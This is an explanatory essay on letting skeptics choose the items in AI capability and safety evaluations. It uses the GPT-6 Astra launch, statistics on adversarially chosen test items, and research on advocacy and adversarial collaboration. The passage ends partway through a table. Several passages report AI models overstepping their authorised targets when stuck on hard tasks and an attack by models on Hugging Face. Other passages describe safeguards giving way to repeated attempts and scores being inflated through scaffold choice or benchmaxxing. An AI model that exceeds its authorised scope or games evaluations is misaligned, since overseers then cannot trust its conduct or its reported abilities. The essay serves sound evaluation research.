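# Letting skeptics choose the tests in AI capability and safety evaluations

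## What it means to let a skeptic choose the tests

Developers of AI models usually support their claims with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The developer decides which benchmarks to run, how to run them, and which scores to put at the top of the announcement. In a skeptic-chosen evaluation, someone who expects the claim to be wrong makes some of these decisions. The skeptic picks some or all of the questions, and the two sides agree on what the result will mean before the model attempts them. Scientists with rival theories sometimes design experiments together on similar terms, and software companies have long paid outsiders to try to break their products.

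The launch of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows the kind of argument that such a protocol is meant to replace. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with three scores: 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems; 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions; and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Tables further down include less flattering scores, such as 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 65.0%. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was not unreasonable to feel that the era of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, had begun. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), the AI researcher Toby Walsh offered to eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that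 an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

Walsh didn't name one, but critics had found something similar in earlier models. In early 2026 a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 meters away, then asked whether he should walk or drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that all four answered "walk", which would leave the car at home. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, a follow-up by the software vendor Opper, 42 of the 53 models answered incorrectly on a single try.

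Hardly anyone seems to have changed sides over the car wash question. Skeptics took the wrong answers as confirmation that AI isn't so intelligent after all, as IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* describes. Epoch AI, a research group that builds and runs benchmarks, says in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) that such "gotchas" deflate the strongest claims of infallibility but probably matter little in practice, since a model in the middle of a larger task would be more likely to catch its own slip. Both readings are possible because nobody had said in advance what the question was meant to test.

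### Who is claiming what

A claim is the statement being tested. "We are in the AGI era" is too vague to be a good claim. Rebecca Johnson, an evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, asked Information Age what "generally smarter than humans" could mean, including which humans, smarter at what, and using which tools. "This agent completes 90% of such tasks" is much better, provided someone has defined "such tasks". An item is a single question, task or attempted misuse used to test a model.

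A skeptic is a party who expects the claim to fail, and a proponent is a party who expects it to hold. The developer, the organisation that built the model, is often the proponent but needn't be. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI, became a proponent of a claim about another company's model by declaring that AGI had arrived with Astra. Skepticism is also specific to a claim. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is probably the best-known doubter of language models, yet Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the system "pretty impressive" and accepted that it was probably a genuine advance. Marcus doubted that success on ARC-AGI-3 proved AGI, and that anyone yet knew how robust the new ability was.

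Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, using prompts, tools, time and money, and it can decide the result of a test. ARC Prize, the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, tested Astra on the same games with two scaffolds (a scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a working loop). The first let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The second preserved the model's reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the first and 99.9% with the second. A skeptic who quotes the lower figure and a proponent who quotes the higher one are both reporting a real measurement, so any claim about the score has to specify the scaffold.

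Elicitation also complicates the car wash story. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* grew out of its researchers' observation that their own interview-coaching system answered "drive" while every standalone model they tried answered "walk". A proponent can therefore blame the bare prompt, though a skeptic can reply that most people type bare prompts.

### Doubts about ability, conduct and danger

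A capability skeptic, such as Walsh or Marcus, expects the model to fail at tasks. The developer wants the model to succeed and is happy to spend money on elicitation, but the worry is that the skeptic won't be.

A safety skeptic expects safeguards or good conduct to fail, so that a model helps with a forbidden request if the request is clever enough, or oversteps its instructions when a task gets difficult. OpenAI also made safety claims for Astra. After its models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model stuck on a hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. The previous model, GPT‑5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. On a separate set of computer tasks, which OpenAI describes as adversarially selected to elicit misbehavior, the rate of bad outcomes was 2.4% for Astra and 22.0%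 for Sol.

In that last test, the developer acted as its own skeptic. The result still has some value because the tasks did catch other models misbehaving. But a safety skeptic will want to know whether a hostile outsider would have found the same 2.4%.

Tests for dangerous abilities reverse the incentives. The reassuring claim is that the model *cannot* do something, such as break into well-defended computer systems, and a skeptic worried about safety expects it to succeed. The developer gains from a weak result, since a strong one brings extra safeguards, restricted access and possibly a delayed release. OpenAI did report a strong result for Astra, which met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's own risk framework. A less candid company could get a weaker result without falsifying anything, by using a poor scaffold. The 37-point gap on ARC-AGI-3 suggests how much ability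 a poor scaffold can hide. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) also points out that if a model can get better at a task through repeated attempts, testing before release doesn't show the most it could do afterwards. The skeptic needs control over elicitation at least as much as over the test items.

A low score on a hacking test pleases both the capability skeptic and the developer who wants to release the model, so the person worried about dangerous abilities is the one who should ask how hard the testers tried to get the model to succeed.

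### Severe tests

The standard argument for valuing an opponent's questions above anyone else's comes from the philosophy of science. Karl Popper held that a theory deserves credit only if it survives tests that could have refuted it. His favourite example was Einstein's prediction that starlight would bend near the sun, which observers of the 1919 eclipse could have disproved. He contrasted it with psychoanalytic theories, which he thought could explain any behaviour and so could not be refuted.

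Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, later made the idea more exact. On Mayo's account, data that agree with a claim are good evidence for it when they come from a severe test, meaning one that the claim would probably fail if it were false. If a model would have passed the test even if the claim were false, its passing is hardly evidence for the claim, however high its score.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks. But the benchmark uses historical software flaws, so a model that had seen them in its training data could score well without much skill. OpenAI recognized this problem and built a second test from flaws disclosed in the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on it, and Sol's score fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Memory may not explain the whole drop, since the new items may simply be harder. Even so, the 39% is better evidence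 of whether Astra can write working attacks than the 100% is. Astra also discovered and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities during the run, so the more severe test, if anything, made it look more capable.

Developers can evidently write severe tests for themselves when they want to. Skeptics have an advantage partly because they have no reason to stop looking for failures once the results are good enough to publish. Their larger advantage is knowledge. Someone who has spent years collecting a technology's failures knows where the next one is likely to be and can write a test item that targets the weakest part of a claim. A skeptic without that knowledge is not much use, and tends to write items that nobody could pass or that models stopped failing two versions ago. Knowledge also depends on access. Marcus complained that enthusiasts got an advance look at Astra and skeptics did not,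 which bears on the quality of the tests skeptics can write as well as on fairness.

Severity also depends on the claim. One wrong answer about a car wash refutes "this model never makes silly mistakes", but it is only weak evidence against "this model gets nine out of ten such questions right", which allows for occasional failures. How many failures should worry a proponent of the second claim can be calculated.

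### How each side can spoil the test

The skeptic can cherry-pick. The car wash question drew 1,499 points and 943 comments on the forum Hacker News, but nobody knows how many other trick questions people tried that week, got sensible answers to, and never posted. A screenshot of a failure doesn't show the search effort, meaning how many items, hours or attempts the skeptic used up before presenting it, so a failure on the third attempt looks the same as one on the three-thousandth.

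The developer can prepare for the test. The crudest way is to train the model on the items. A subtler way is benchmaxxing, which Epoch AI defines as prioritizing high benchmark scores even while a model lags at the abilities the benchmarks are supposed to measure. Others use the word for re-running a test under different conditions until the score improves. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) tracked the figures in the Astra announcement through archived copies. The reported hallucination rate, which measures false statements on an internal test, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2% within about a day. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the accompanying technical document didn't even give the number of test items.

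OpenAI said that scores vary by a few points with the exact version of the model, the scaffold and the run, and that it was making corrections. That may well be true, and some of the changes favoured Anthropic's models. But an outsider could not tell whether OpenAI was correcting the scores or choosing among them.

The two dangers are hard to handle together because the obvious remedy for one makes the other worse. If the skeptic keeps the items secret until the day of the test, the developer can't train on them, but it also can't object to unfair ones beforehand. Showing them early lets everyone check them, but it also lets the developer train on them.

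### From Smith's proposal to saturated benchmarks

The idea of giving an adversary a formal role in testing language software is older than today's chatbots. *Adversarial Evaluation for Models of Natural Language* (Smith, 2012) criticized fixed test sets. Researchers could compare models easily by reusing the same test set indefinitely, but a whole field might end up fitting its models to the quirks of one dataset. And a high score showed only that a model had reproduced what particular annotators, with particular training, would have written.

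Smith proposed dividing the work among competing researchers. One, named Zellig after the linguist Zellig Harris, takes a genuine sentence and makes a corrupted copy. Another, named Claude after Claude Shannon (and unrelated to Anthropic's model), sees both in random order and tries to pick out the fake. Zellig tries to make Claude choose wrongly as often as possible. In a fuller version, a third researcher, John, selects the genuine sentences and has to justify the selection.

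The test's usefulness depends on how Zellig corrupts the original. If Zellig just copies it, no Claude can do better than chance, and if the corruption is clumsy, every Claude wins. Smith thinks a good Zellig stumps the models of the day, but not all to the same degree. The car wash question meets that standard fairly well, since 11 of the 53 models in Opper's test got it right.

Smith's scheme made writing hard items a skilled job with its own score, whereas most evaluations had treated it as a chore to finish before the real work. But the scheme avoided the quarrels of a live dispute. The fake sentence was deliberately made fake, so no referee had to decide the right answer, and no company's reputation depended on the outcome. Smith left open whether performers could cheat or collude, and whether researchers would pursue the score and neglect language.

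In 2012, a field could use the same fixed test sets for years, but that is no longer true. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish them or measure further progress. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes new benchmarks as being created and solved with "clockwork regularity".

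Epoch AI added FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025 to a benchmark that already contained hundreds of original problems. Professors and postdocs wrote most of the fifty new ones, each typically compressing a few weeks of research into a question with a checkable answer. The best score at launch was about 5%, and Epoch's website suggested that some of the problems might resist AI for decades. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet, recounts how Astra scored 97.6% fourteen months later, in September 2026, and solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated. Jay Pantone, who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts and that Astra's solution was close to his own.

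The result is a real achievement, but a skeptic could still object to the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* discloses that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset of it. A revision in June 2026 also addressed errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers and left 43 problems in Tier 4. However, results on new, unpublished questions don't obviously support the skeptic. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, points to a new set of fifty unpublished problems in theoretical physics, which might typically take a world expert up to a day each. Astra solved 98% of them for under three dollars each.

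Harder fixed tests exist. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave models 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026, and Astra scored 3%. No human had solved those problems either, so a low score there doesn't support Walsh's prediction about eight-year-olds. Most of the work people want AI to do is harder than the exams on which the best model gets nearly full marks and easier than the problems nobody has solved, and skeptics and proponents still disagree about that work. Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that useful new tests would have to give up some of the old conveniences, such as text-only questions, short tasks or easy grading. In one of its experiments, the best models scored only about 40% when matching the labelled pieces of an IKEA kit to the steps in the manual, a weakness that somebody had to suspect before anyone could measure it.

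## What a pass or a failure on a skeptic's test shows

How well a few correct answers predict a model's performance on the next thousand questions depends on who picked the few. In the simplest case, they are picked at random. If a model fails on a proportion p of all the cases that a claim covers, it passes one random item with probability 1 − p and n random items with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that fails on one case in a hundred will therefore pass 20 random items in a row about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82), so 20 straight passes give little support to a developer's claim.

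If n random items produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound is the failure rate p at which a run with no failures would have a 5% chance of happening, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, the solution is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Twenty items without a failure therefore rule out only failure rates above about 15%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 300 items, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000. It is cheap to run 3,000 short questions but expensive to run 3,000 software tasks that each take a day and need an expert to grade them. A skeptic who knows where failures are likely might need far fewer items.

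### Twenty items from someone who knows where to look

Suppose a model fails in either 1% of cases (a bad model) or 0.1% (a good one), and nobody outside the company knows which. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a test result favours one possibility, by dividing the result's probability under that possibility by its probability under the other. A good model passes all of 20 random items 98% of the time and a bad one 82% of the time, so a clean run favours "good" by only 1.2 to 1.

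If a skeptic picks the 20 items instead, and those items are 20 times as likely as random ones to expose a failure, the hit rate (the share of a chooser's items on which the model fails) is 20% for the bad model and 2% for the good one. The bad model then passes all 20 about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰), and the good one 67% of the time (0.98²⁰), so passing all 20 favours "good" by about 58 to 1. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should be 98% sure that the model is good if it passes the skeptic's test, but only 55% sure if it passes the random one. A random test would need about 450 items, all passed, to provide equally strong evidence.

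By contrast, a failure on one of the skeptic's 20 items is less alarming than a failure on a random item, because a good model fails at least one of the 20 a third of the time.

| Result on 20 items | Random items | Skeptic's items |
|---|---|---|
| No failures | 1.2 to 1 for "good" | 58 to 1 for "good" |
| At least one failure | 9 to 1 for "bad" | 3 to 1 for "bad" |
| Exactly one failure | 8 to 1 for "bad" | 5 to 1 for "good" |
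| Exactly two failures | 85 to 1 for "bad" | 3 to 1 for "bad" |
| Exactly three failures | 860 to 1 for "bad" | 32 to 1 for "bad" |

The third row is surprising because a single failure favours the proponent. A bad model should fail about four of the skeptic's 20 items, so a model that fails only one has done much better than a bad model usually does. The evidence counts against the model only if it fails at least two. "At least one failure" combines the single-failure result with the results that count against the model, so if the two sides agree only that "a failure" will count against the model, they will wrongly treat a single failure as evidence against it.

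The failure rates and the factor of 20 are invented, but the hit rates are realistic. On OpenAI's adversarially selected computer tasks, the hit rates were 22.0% for GPT‑5.6 Sol and 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra, close to the 20% and 2% above. We can't tell from those figures how often either model misbehaves in ordinary use, because nobody has published the factor that connects the two rates.

### When the skeptic is less good than that

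An ignorant skeptic picks items that are no more likely than random ones to hit a failure. The hit rates drop back to 1% and 0.1%, and the ratio drops from 58 to 1 back to 1.2 to 1. A model can get 20 out of 20 whether the skeptic was informed or ignorant, so readers can't tell from the score whether the questions were any good.

Even modest doubt about the skeptic's competence makes a clean run much weaker evidence that a model is good. If there is a 10% chance that the skeptic is incompetent, a clean run favors the model being good by less than 8 to 1, and if the chance is 50%, by only 2 to 1. A bad model rarely gets past a competent skeptic, so when one does have a clean run, the most likely explanation is that the skeptic was incompetent. A developer with a good model should therefore want the most capable skeptic available and some proof of that skeptic's ability. Trying the skeptic's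 items on other models first, as Opper did with the car wash question, would provide some of that proof.

But a high hit rate isn't enough by itself. If good and bad models fail the skeptic's items equally often, because the items are impossible or the answer key is wrong, the likelihood ratio is 1 to 1 whether the model passes or fails. The worked example assumed that the skeptic's skill multiplies both models' failure rates by 20, but the multiplier may differ between them. Perhaps the good model is good because its developer fixed the weaknesses this skeptic knows about. Then the skeptic's hit rate on it might be 0.1% instead of 2%, and one or more failures would favour "bad" by about 50 to 1. Or perhaps the developer of a bad model fixed those weaknesses and nothing else, in which case a pass is almost no evidence that the model is good.

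The calculation also treats the items as independent. Suppose a skeptic writes 20 versions of the car wash question, and any model that falls for one falls for all of them. The 20 items then provide only as much evidence as one. Passing them favours "good" by 0.98 to 0.8, or about 1.2 to 1, the same as passing 20 random items chosen without the skeptic.

### A claim is relative to its examiner

The factor of 20 depends on the particular skeptic and the particular model. *Pseudointelligence* (Murty, Paradise and Sharma, 2023) builds a formal theory of evaluation around this dependence. The idea comes from the theory of computation, where a sequence is pseudorandom if a given observer can't tell it from a truly random one. In the paper's illustration, Tessa tosses a coin and Obi calls heads or tails. The toss is random enough if Obi has only his eyesight, but not if he has sensors that measure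 how the coin leaves Tessa's hand and a computer that can work out the physics in a millisecond.

Murty and colleagues argue that a claim about a model's capability is incomplete until someone specifies the evaluator. Their evaluator asks a series of questions, each of which may depend on earlier answers, and then accepts or rejects the respondent as truly having the capability. They compare the probability that the evaluator accepts the model with the probability that it accepts a source that truly has the capability. If the gap is no bigger than some small number ε, this evaluator can't distinguish the model from the source. Another evaluator with more examples to learn from or more computing power might still distinguish them.

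Under this definition, a skeptic who asks impossible questions rejects the genuine expert as often as the model, so the gap is zero. The practical equivalent would be to give the skeptic's items to competent people as well as to the model.

The theory also suggests that a pass from the same skeptic becomes weaker evidence as models advance. Murty and colleagues say that when developers put more resources into models, evaluators need more as well, although they leave proving how much to future work. A skeptic using the same tricks might justify odds of 58 to 1 this year and about 1.2 to 1 two models later. They are also wary of self-evaluation, because a model and an evaluator derived from it are likely to share blind spots. In their framework, the evaluator has to learn from its own independent examples before its approval can support a claim.

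### One failure out of thousands

So far, everyone has seen the results of all 20 items the skeptic brought, but a screenshot on social media shows only what someone chose to post. If that person tried ordinary items and would have posted any failure they found, how strong the evidence from a posted failure is depends on how many items they tried.

| Random items tried | Odds that one posted failure gives for "bad" |
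|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 20 | 9 to 1 |
| 300 | 3.7 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 3,000 | 1.05 to 1 |

After 3,000 tries, the good model has a 95% chance of having failed at least once, and the bad one is practically certain to have done so, so the public can learn almost nothing from the screenshot about which model produced it. With the skilled skeptic, whose hit rates are 20% and 2%, this happens even sooner, and both models are almost certain to have failed by 300 items. When the skeptic is more skilled, a run without failures is stronger evidence that the model is good, and a single failure is weaker evidence that it is bad.

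A failure can count in the model's favour if the skeptic reports how many items they tried. Suppose the first failure came on the 1,000th random item. A bad model would almost surely have failed long before, so the 999 passes and the one failure together favour "good" by about 840 to 1. A first failure counts against the model if it comes before about the 255th item, and in its favour if it comes later. Some skeptics therefore have a motive not to log their attempts, since the log can turn a screenshot of a failure into evidence that the model is good.

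### Claims that one counterexample refutes

None of this arithmetic helps a developer who has claimed that something never happens. A single real counterexample refutes that claim, however many attempts the skeptic needed to find it. The developer can still dispute whether the item was fair or the grading correct, but if those objections fail, the claim is false.

A rate claim, such as "this agent completes 90% of such tasks", predicts some failures, so finding one isn't an objection. Even a high failure rate on a skeptic's items isn't an objection, because the skeptic looked for tasks the agent would fail. An agent that fails 40% of those items may still fail only 10% of "such tasks" overall. Estimating the overall rate from the skeptic's results requires either a reliable estimate of the skeptic's skill at finding failures or some random items mixed in with the chosen ones.

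Many public claims don't make clear whether they are universal. "This safeguard blocks such requests" could mean all of them or nearly all, and a developer may mean all when announcing the safeguard but nearly all once someone finds a counterexample. Claims of inability, like "this model cannot find new software vulnerabilities", are universal, so a single success refutes them. Toby Walsh's offer to eat his hat rests on the opposite kind of claim, that there is some trivial thing Astra can't do. He needs only one example to win, and because he set no deadline, he can't lose however many attempts to find one fail.

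A safeguard can have a low failure rate and still offer little protection against misuse. If it fails on 0.1% of attempts, someone who makes 3,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting through. A claim about effort would be more useful, for example that no expert gets past the safeguard within 100 hours. This is a universal claim with a limit on effort, and skeptics are well placed to test it. Attackers, like skeptics, pick their requests to make a safeguard fail, so a skeptic's hit rate is close to the rate that matters for misuse, provided that the skeptic is about as able and persistent as the attackers. A skeptic's hit rate exaggerates the trouble ordinary users will have with an agent, because they don't pick their tasks to make it fail.

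### Evidence from people with a stake in the answer

The calculations assume that the skeptic has a fixed hit rate. In practice, skeptics and developers both choose how hard to look and what to report. Economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly with lawyers, lobbyists and sellers in mind.

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In their setting, the parties can hide information but can't forge it. They argue that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker is shrewd and knows what the parties know about and want, because such a decision maker assumes the worst about anything a party leaves out. A developer with a mediocre score then does better to publish it than to be taken for one with a terrible score. The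 same reasoning applies to each lower score, until only the developers with the very worst scores have any reason to withhold them.

People don't learn to treat withheld information as a bad sign without practice. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple laboratory game in which one player could disclose private information to another. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest, and many of the other players were not suspicious enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of a model announcement are in a worse position, since most don't know which benchmarks the company ran and left out.

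For readers like these, Milgrom and Roberts find that competition isn't generally sufficient either. It can be if the parties' interests are opposed enough, because each side will want to publish what the other wants to bury. A proponent and a skeptic seem to fit that description, but the result applies to information that the parties already have. A developer may have thousands of internal test runs that the skeptic has never seen, so the skeptic's opposition doesn't guarantee that an embarrassing result among them will be disclosed.

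So someone has to look for the evidence, and *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why that may take two people. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) summarises and extends the reasoning. A decision maker wants the arguments for and against a change, but can tie an investigator's pay only to the final decision, since a contract can't easily specify the quality of evidence. A lone investigator who has found a good argument for the change has no reason to look for one against it, because the two would cancel out and the decision, and therefore the pay, would be the same as if the investigator had found nothing. If the decision maker hires one advocate for each side, both have a reason to search.

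The minimum reward can also be calculated. Suppose each search costs K and succeeds with probability x. An advocate whose pay depends on winning wins only by finding something when the other side finds nothing, so the reward must be at least K/[x(1 − x)]. If a search costs $1,000 and succeeds one time in five, the reward must be at least $6,250.

Beniers and colleagues add that having the advocates take turns can work better. If both search at once and one finds something early, the other can no longer win outright and will stop searching unless there is a reward for a draw. But that reward would also go to advocates who did nothing. If one side goes first, the decision maker can set the other's reward after seeing what the first found. However, the decision then takes longer or rests on less information. AI evaluation mostly follows this order already, since the developer publishes and then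 skeptics respond, though usually after the launch.

The model assumes that advocates can't find evidence for a cause without merit, so any evidence they find shows that the cause has some. AI tests often break this assumption. It fits universal claims well, because an AI system that never does X will never supply an example of doing it. It doesn't fit claims about how often a system fails, because even a good system sometimes fails, and a skeptic with enough time will always find a failure. Paying skeptics to search harder then turns up more failures, but they are no more informative unless someone also counts the passes.

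Counting the passes matters because people who search hard for evidence may also hide some of what they find. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models an adviser who wants the same outcome as the decision maker but starts with a different opinion about the facts. Such an adviser searches harder than a like-minded one, because evidence might persuade the decision maker and because reporting none looks suspicious. The adviser also withholds evidence that favors the opposing view. On balance, the decision maker should still choose an adviser whose opinion differs at least a little from their own.

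Che and Kartik distinguish this from a difference in preferences, where the adviser would want a different decision even if the facts were settled. Such an adviser doesn't expect evidence to change the decision maker's mind, so has less reason to search for it, and a small difference in preferences may bring no net benefit. For AI tests, this favours a researcher who thinks the model will fail over a competitor who only wants it to. Publishing every result would prevent results from being withheld, but the researcher would still have the stronger reason to search, because they expect to be right.

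### Showing the best, or the worst, of many results

A party with many results can also choose which ones to show. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) examines when this hurts the evaluator and finds that it sometimes doesn't. In the paper's model, each result is the truth plus random noise, and the evaluator sees the n highest of k results. If the noise is normally distributed and the evaluator knows k, the best of several results is more informative than one picked at random.

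Suppose a developer runs a benchmark ten times and publishes only the top score. If the noise is normally distributed, the top score is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the truth, and a reader who knows about the ten runs can subtract that. The remaining error is only about 59% as large as the error in a single run, because the best of ten varies less than one run does. Publishing all ten scores would be better still. With exponential noise, which has a longer upper tail, the best of several runs varies more than a single run, so selection makes the estimate worse. Gumbel noise is exactly in between. Selection then only adds a constant, and once the reader subtracts it, the top score is no more accurate than a single run.

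A skeptic shows a model's worst results, so how informative they are depends on the lower tail of its scores. If the scores vary modestly around the model's true level, the worst of ten is quite informative about that level. If the model is nearly always excellent and occasionally absurd, the worst of ten mostly shows whether an absurd case came up. The models that told a man to walk to the car wash seem closer to the second kind.

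When a failure goes viral, the people who see it don't know k, the extent of selection. Di Tillio and colleagues find that such uncertainty tends to harm the evaluator, although with normal noise a selected result can still be better than a random one, particularly for an evaluator who was inclined to reject from the start.

The bigger problem is that most AI test items are pass or fail, and according to the paper, such two-valued noise violates an assumption of its model. As k goes to infinity, an evaluator who knows k learns the truth exactly for a large class of noise distributions. With pass-or-fail items, the worst result in that limit is a failure for good and bad models alike, so the evaluator learns nothing, as the screenshot table suggested. This is an argument for asking skeptics to choose tasks with graded scores, such as how far an agent got before it went wrong, when such scores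 exist.

Rules that are too strict can also discourage testing. Di Tillio and colleagues construct an example in which the evaluator could forbid selection but does better by allowing it, because a researcher who can't select has too little to gain and doesn't collect any data. An unpaid skeptic who must publish every pass might likewise see too little to gain and not run any tests.

### Small budgets and parties who like a muddle

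Skeptics usually have less money than the other side, which can limit how much their tests show. In the worked example, if the skeptic can afford only five items instead of 20, a clean run favours "good" by 2.8 to 1 instead of 58 to 1. Recruiting more skeptics is the natural remedy, but it may not help. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosing verifiable information is costly, each informant may reveal less because others are revealing more, and the person they inform can end up worse off with additional informants. Five skeptics who each assume that another will write up the dull results could therefore be less useful than one who is under contract to report them.

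The theories also assume that each party wants to win the argument, but some would be content if nobody won. A commentator whose audience enjoys the quarrel, or a company with a disappointing model, may be better off if the public gives up trying to understand the evidence. Persson (2017), in *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload*, shows that when firms compete for consumers' limited attention, consumers can end up knowing less because they get more information than they can absorb. A firm may overload them on purpose to hide important information. In an AI dispute, a skeptic could do this with 200 screenshots, or a developer with 40 benchmark tables, even if every item were accurate.

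Opposed interests don't protect the reader here, since the two sides can together submit more than the reader can absorb. A limit on what each may submit might help. Gössl, Kusterer and Wambach (2019), in *Searching for evidence: less can be more*, study two opposed parties who pay to look for evidence on a question with many dimensions, when one of them has more to gain from winning. They examine the effect of reducing the number of dimensions open to investigation. In most disputes about AI models, the party with more to gain also has the larger testing budget.

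## Agreeing on the claim and the scoring with an opponent

Opponents can also agree on the rules of a test before either has any results. Scientists call this adversarial collaboration. Two researchers who expect different results from the same experiment design it together, write down their predictions, and promise to publish whatever they find. An arbiter whom both trust usually settles disputes about the design and keeps the data.

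The organisational psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez worked this way in the 1980s, with Edwin Locke as the arbiter. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman thought the method was new when they published *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001). A few months later, they apologised to Latham, Erez and Locke in an *Erratum* (2001), because Locke had told them the method was good but not new.

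Mellers and her co-authors adapted an earlier protocol of Kahneman's into one with eight steps, which would suit a dispute about an AI agent with few changes. Suppose a developer claims that its agent completes 90% of a certain kind of bookkeeping task, and a skeptic expects closer to 60%. They first need to agree on the wording of a prediction that one makes and the other denies. "The agent will complete at least 80 of these 100 tasks, as graded by this accountant" would work, since the developer expects the agent to reach 80 and the skeptic doesn't.

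The two then design the test together. Each says beforehand which results would change their mind, at least a little, and how they would interpret an unexpected result. The arbiter records these statements so that nobody can later dispute who predicted what. Today the parties would also preregister the plan, depositing their predictions, methods and scoring in a public registry before anyone sees the data. Any reader can then check whether the scoring changed after the results came in.

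Afterwards, everyone signs one article. The arbiter can write the introduction, the results and the points of agreement, and parties who still disagree add their own discussions, at a length fixed in advance. The arbiter also controls the data. If one side stops cooperating, the arbiter can publish with the other and report what happened, so neither a developer nor a skeptic can suppress an unfavorable result by withdrawing.

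Both sides also accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may propose another experiment after seeing the results. If they disagree about unpublished data, they include a replication that both accept. A skeptic who distrusts a developer's internal test runs could ask for a similar replication.

### Finding out what the disagreement is about

Latham and Erez disagreed about whether people commit to a goal and perform better when they have helped to set it. Erez thought so, Latham thought it made little difference, and both had experiments to support their view. SIOP's *It Was Science at Its Best*, a column from a society of organisational psychologists, recounts how they went through each other's studies with Locke present and listed everything that might explain their conflicting results. For instance, only Erez's subjects had discussed goals in groups, and Erez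 had worked in Israel while Latham had worked in North America.

They also found that their experimenters spoke to subjects differently. Latham's experimenters thanked the subjects for taking part and told them that the goal was difficult but attainable. Erez's experimenters told them what score to get and how many minutes they had. Published papers don't always include details like these, so a reader comparing the two sets of results could easily have missed them.

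Latham and Erez planned two joint experiments and ended up running four. They concluded that an assigned goal works as well as a jointly set one if the person assigning it gives a reason and some encouragement. Most of the other suspected factors, including group discussion and cultural values, had little effect or changed people's commitment without changing their performance. Assigned goals seem to have looked less effective because of the curt instructions that came with them.

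Prompts and scaffolds affect AI test results in the same way. People who quote different ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra are in Latham and Erez's position, and they would probably learn more from reading each other's setups than from running another benchmark.

Language models can now do some of this preliminary sorting. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a dispute between two camps of psychologists. People tend to overestimate the percentage of minority faces in a display, and the camps disagreed about whether they overestimate more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority where the observer lives. Language models extracted each camp's propositions from the literature, organised them, and drafted experiments. The researchers refined the drafts into two preregistered experiments that varied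 the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic make-up of the participants' communities.

The extra overestimation did occur, and the two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged when they saw the results, which is a better outcome than most adversarial collaborations reach. But the researchers didn't compare their method with an adversarial collaboration run without AI, so the convergence may have had nothing to do with the models.

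### Predictions that the other side denies

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman were arguing about a fictional woman called Linda, who is outspoken, bright and concerned about social justice. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found that most people judge "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" to be more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". The first statement can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This mistake is called the conjunction effect. Kahneman thought people made it because they were judging how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each group.

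Ralph Hertwig suspected that the effect came from the ambiguity of the word "and". Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party means both groups, and people who read "bank tellers and active feminists" that way aren't wrong to give it a higher number than "bank tellers" alone. He proposed a less ambiguous wording, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", and predicted that the effect would vanish. Kahneman accepted the wording as fair and predicted that the effect would remain.

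Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data. Separate groups of students each estimated how many of 100 people like Linda would fit one description, so the effect shows up as a higher average estimate for feminist bank tellers than for bank tellers.

| Experiment | Bank tellers | With "and" | With "and are" |
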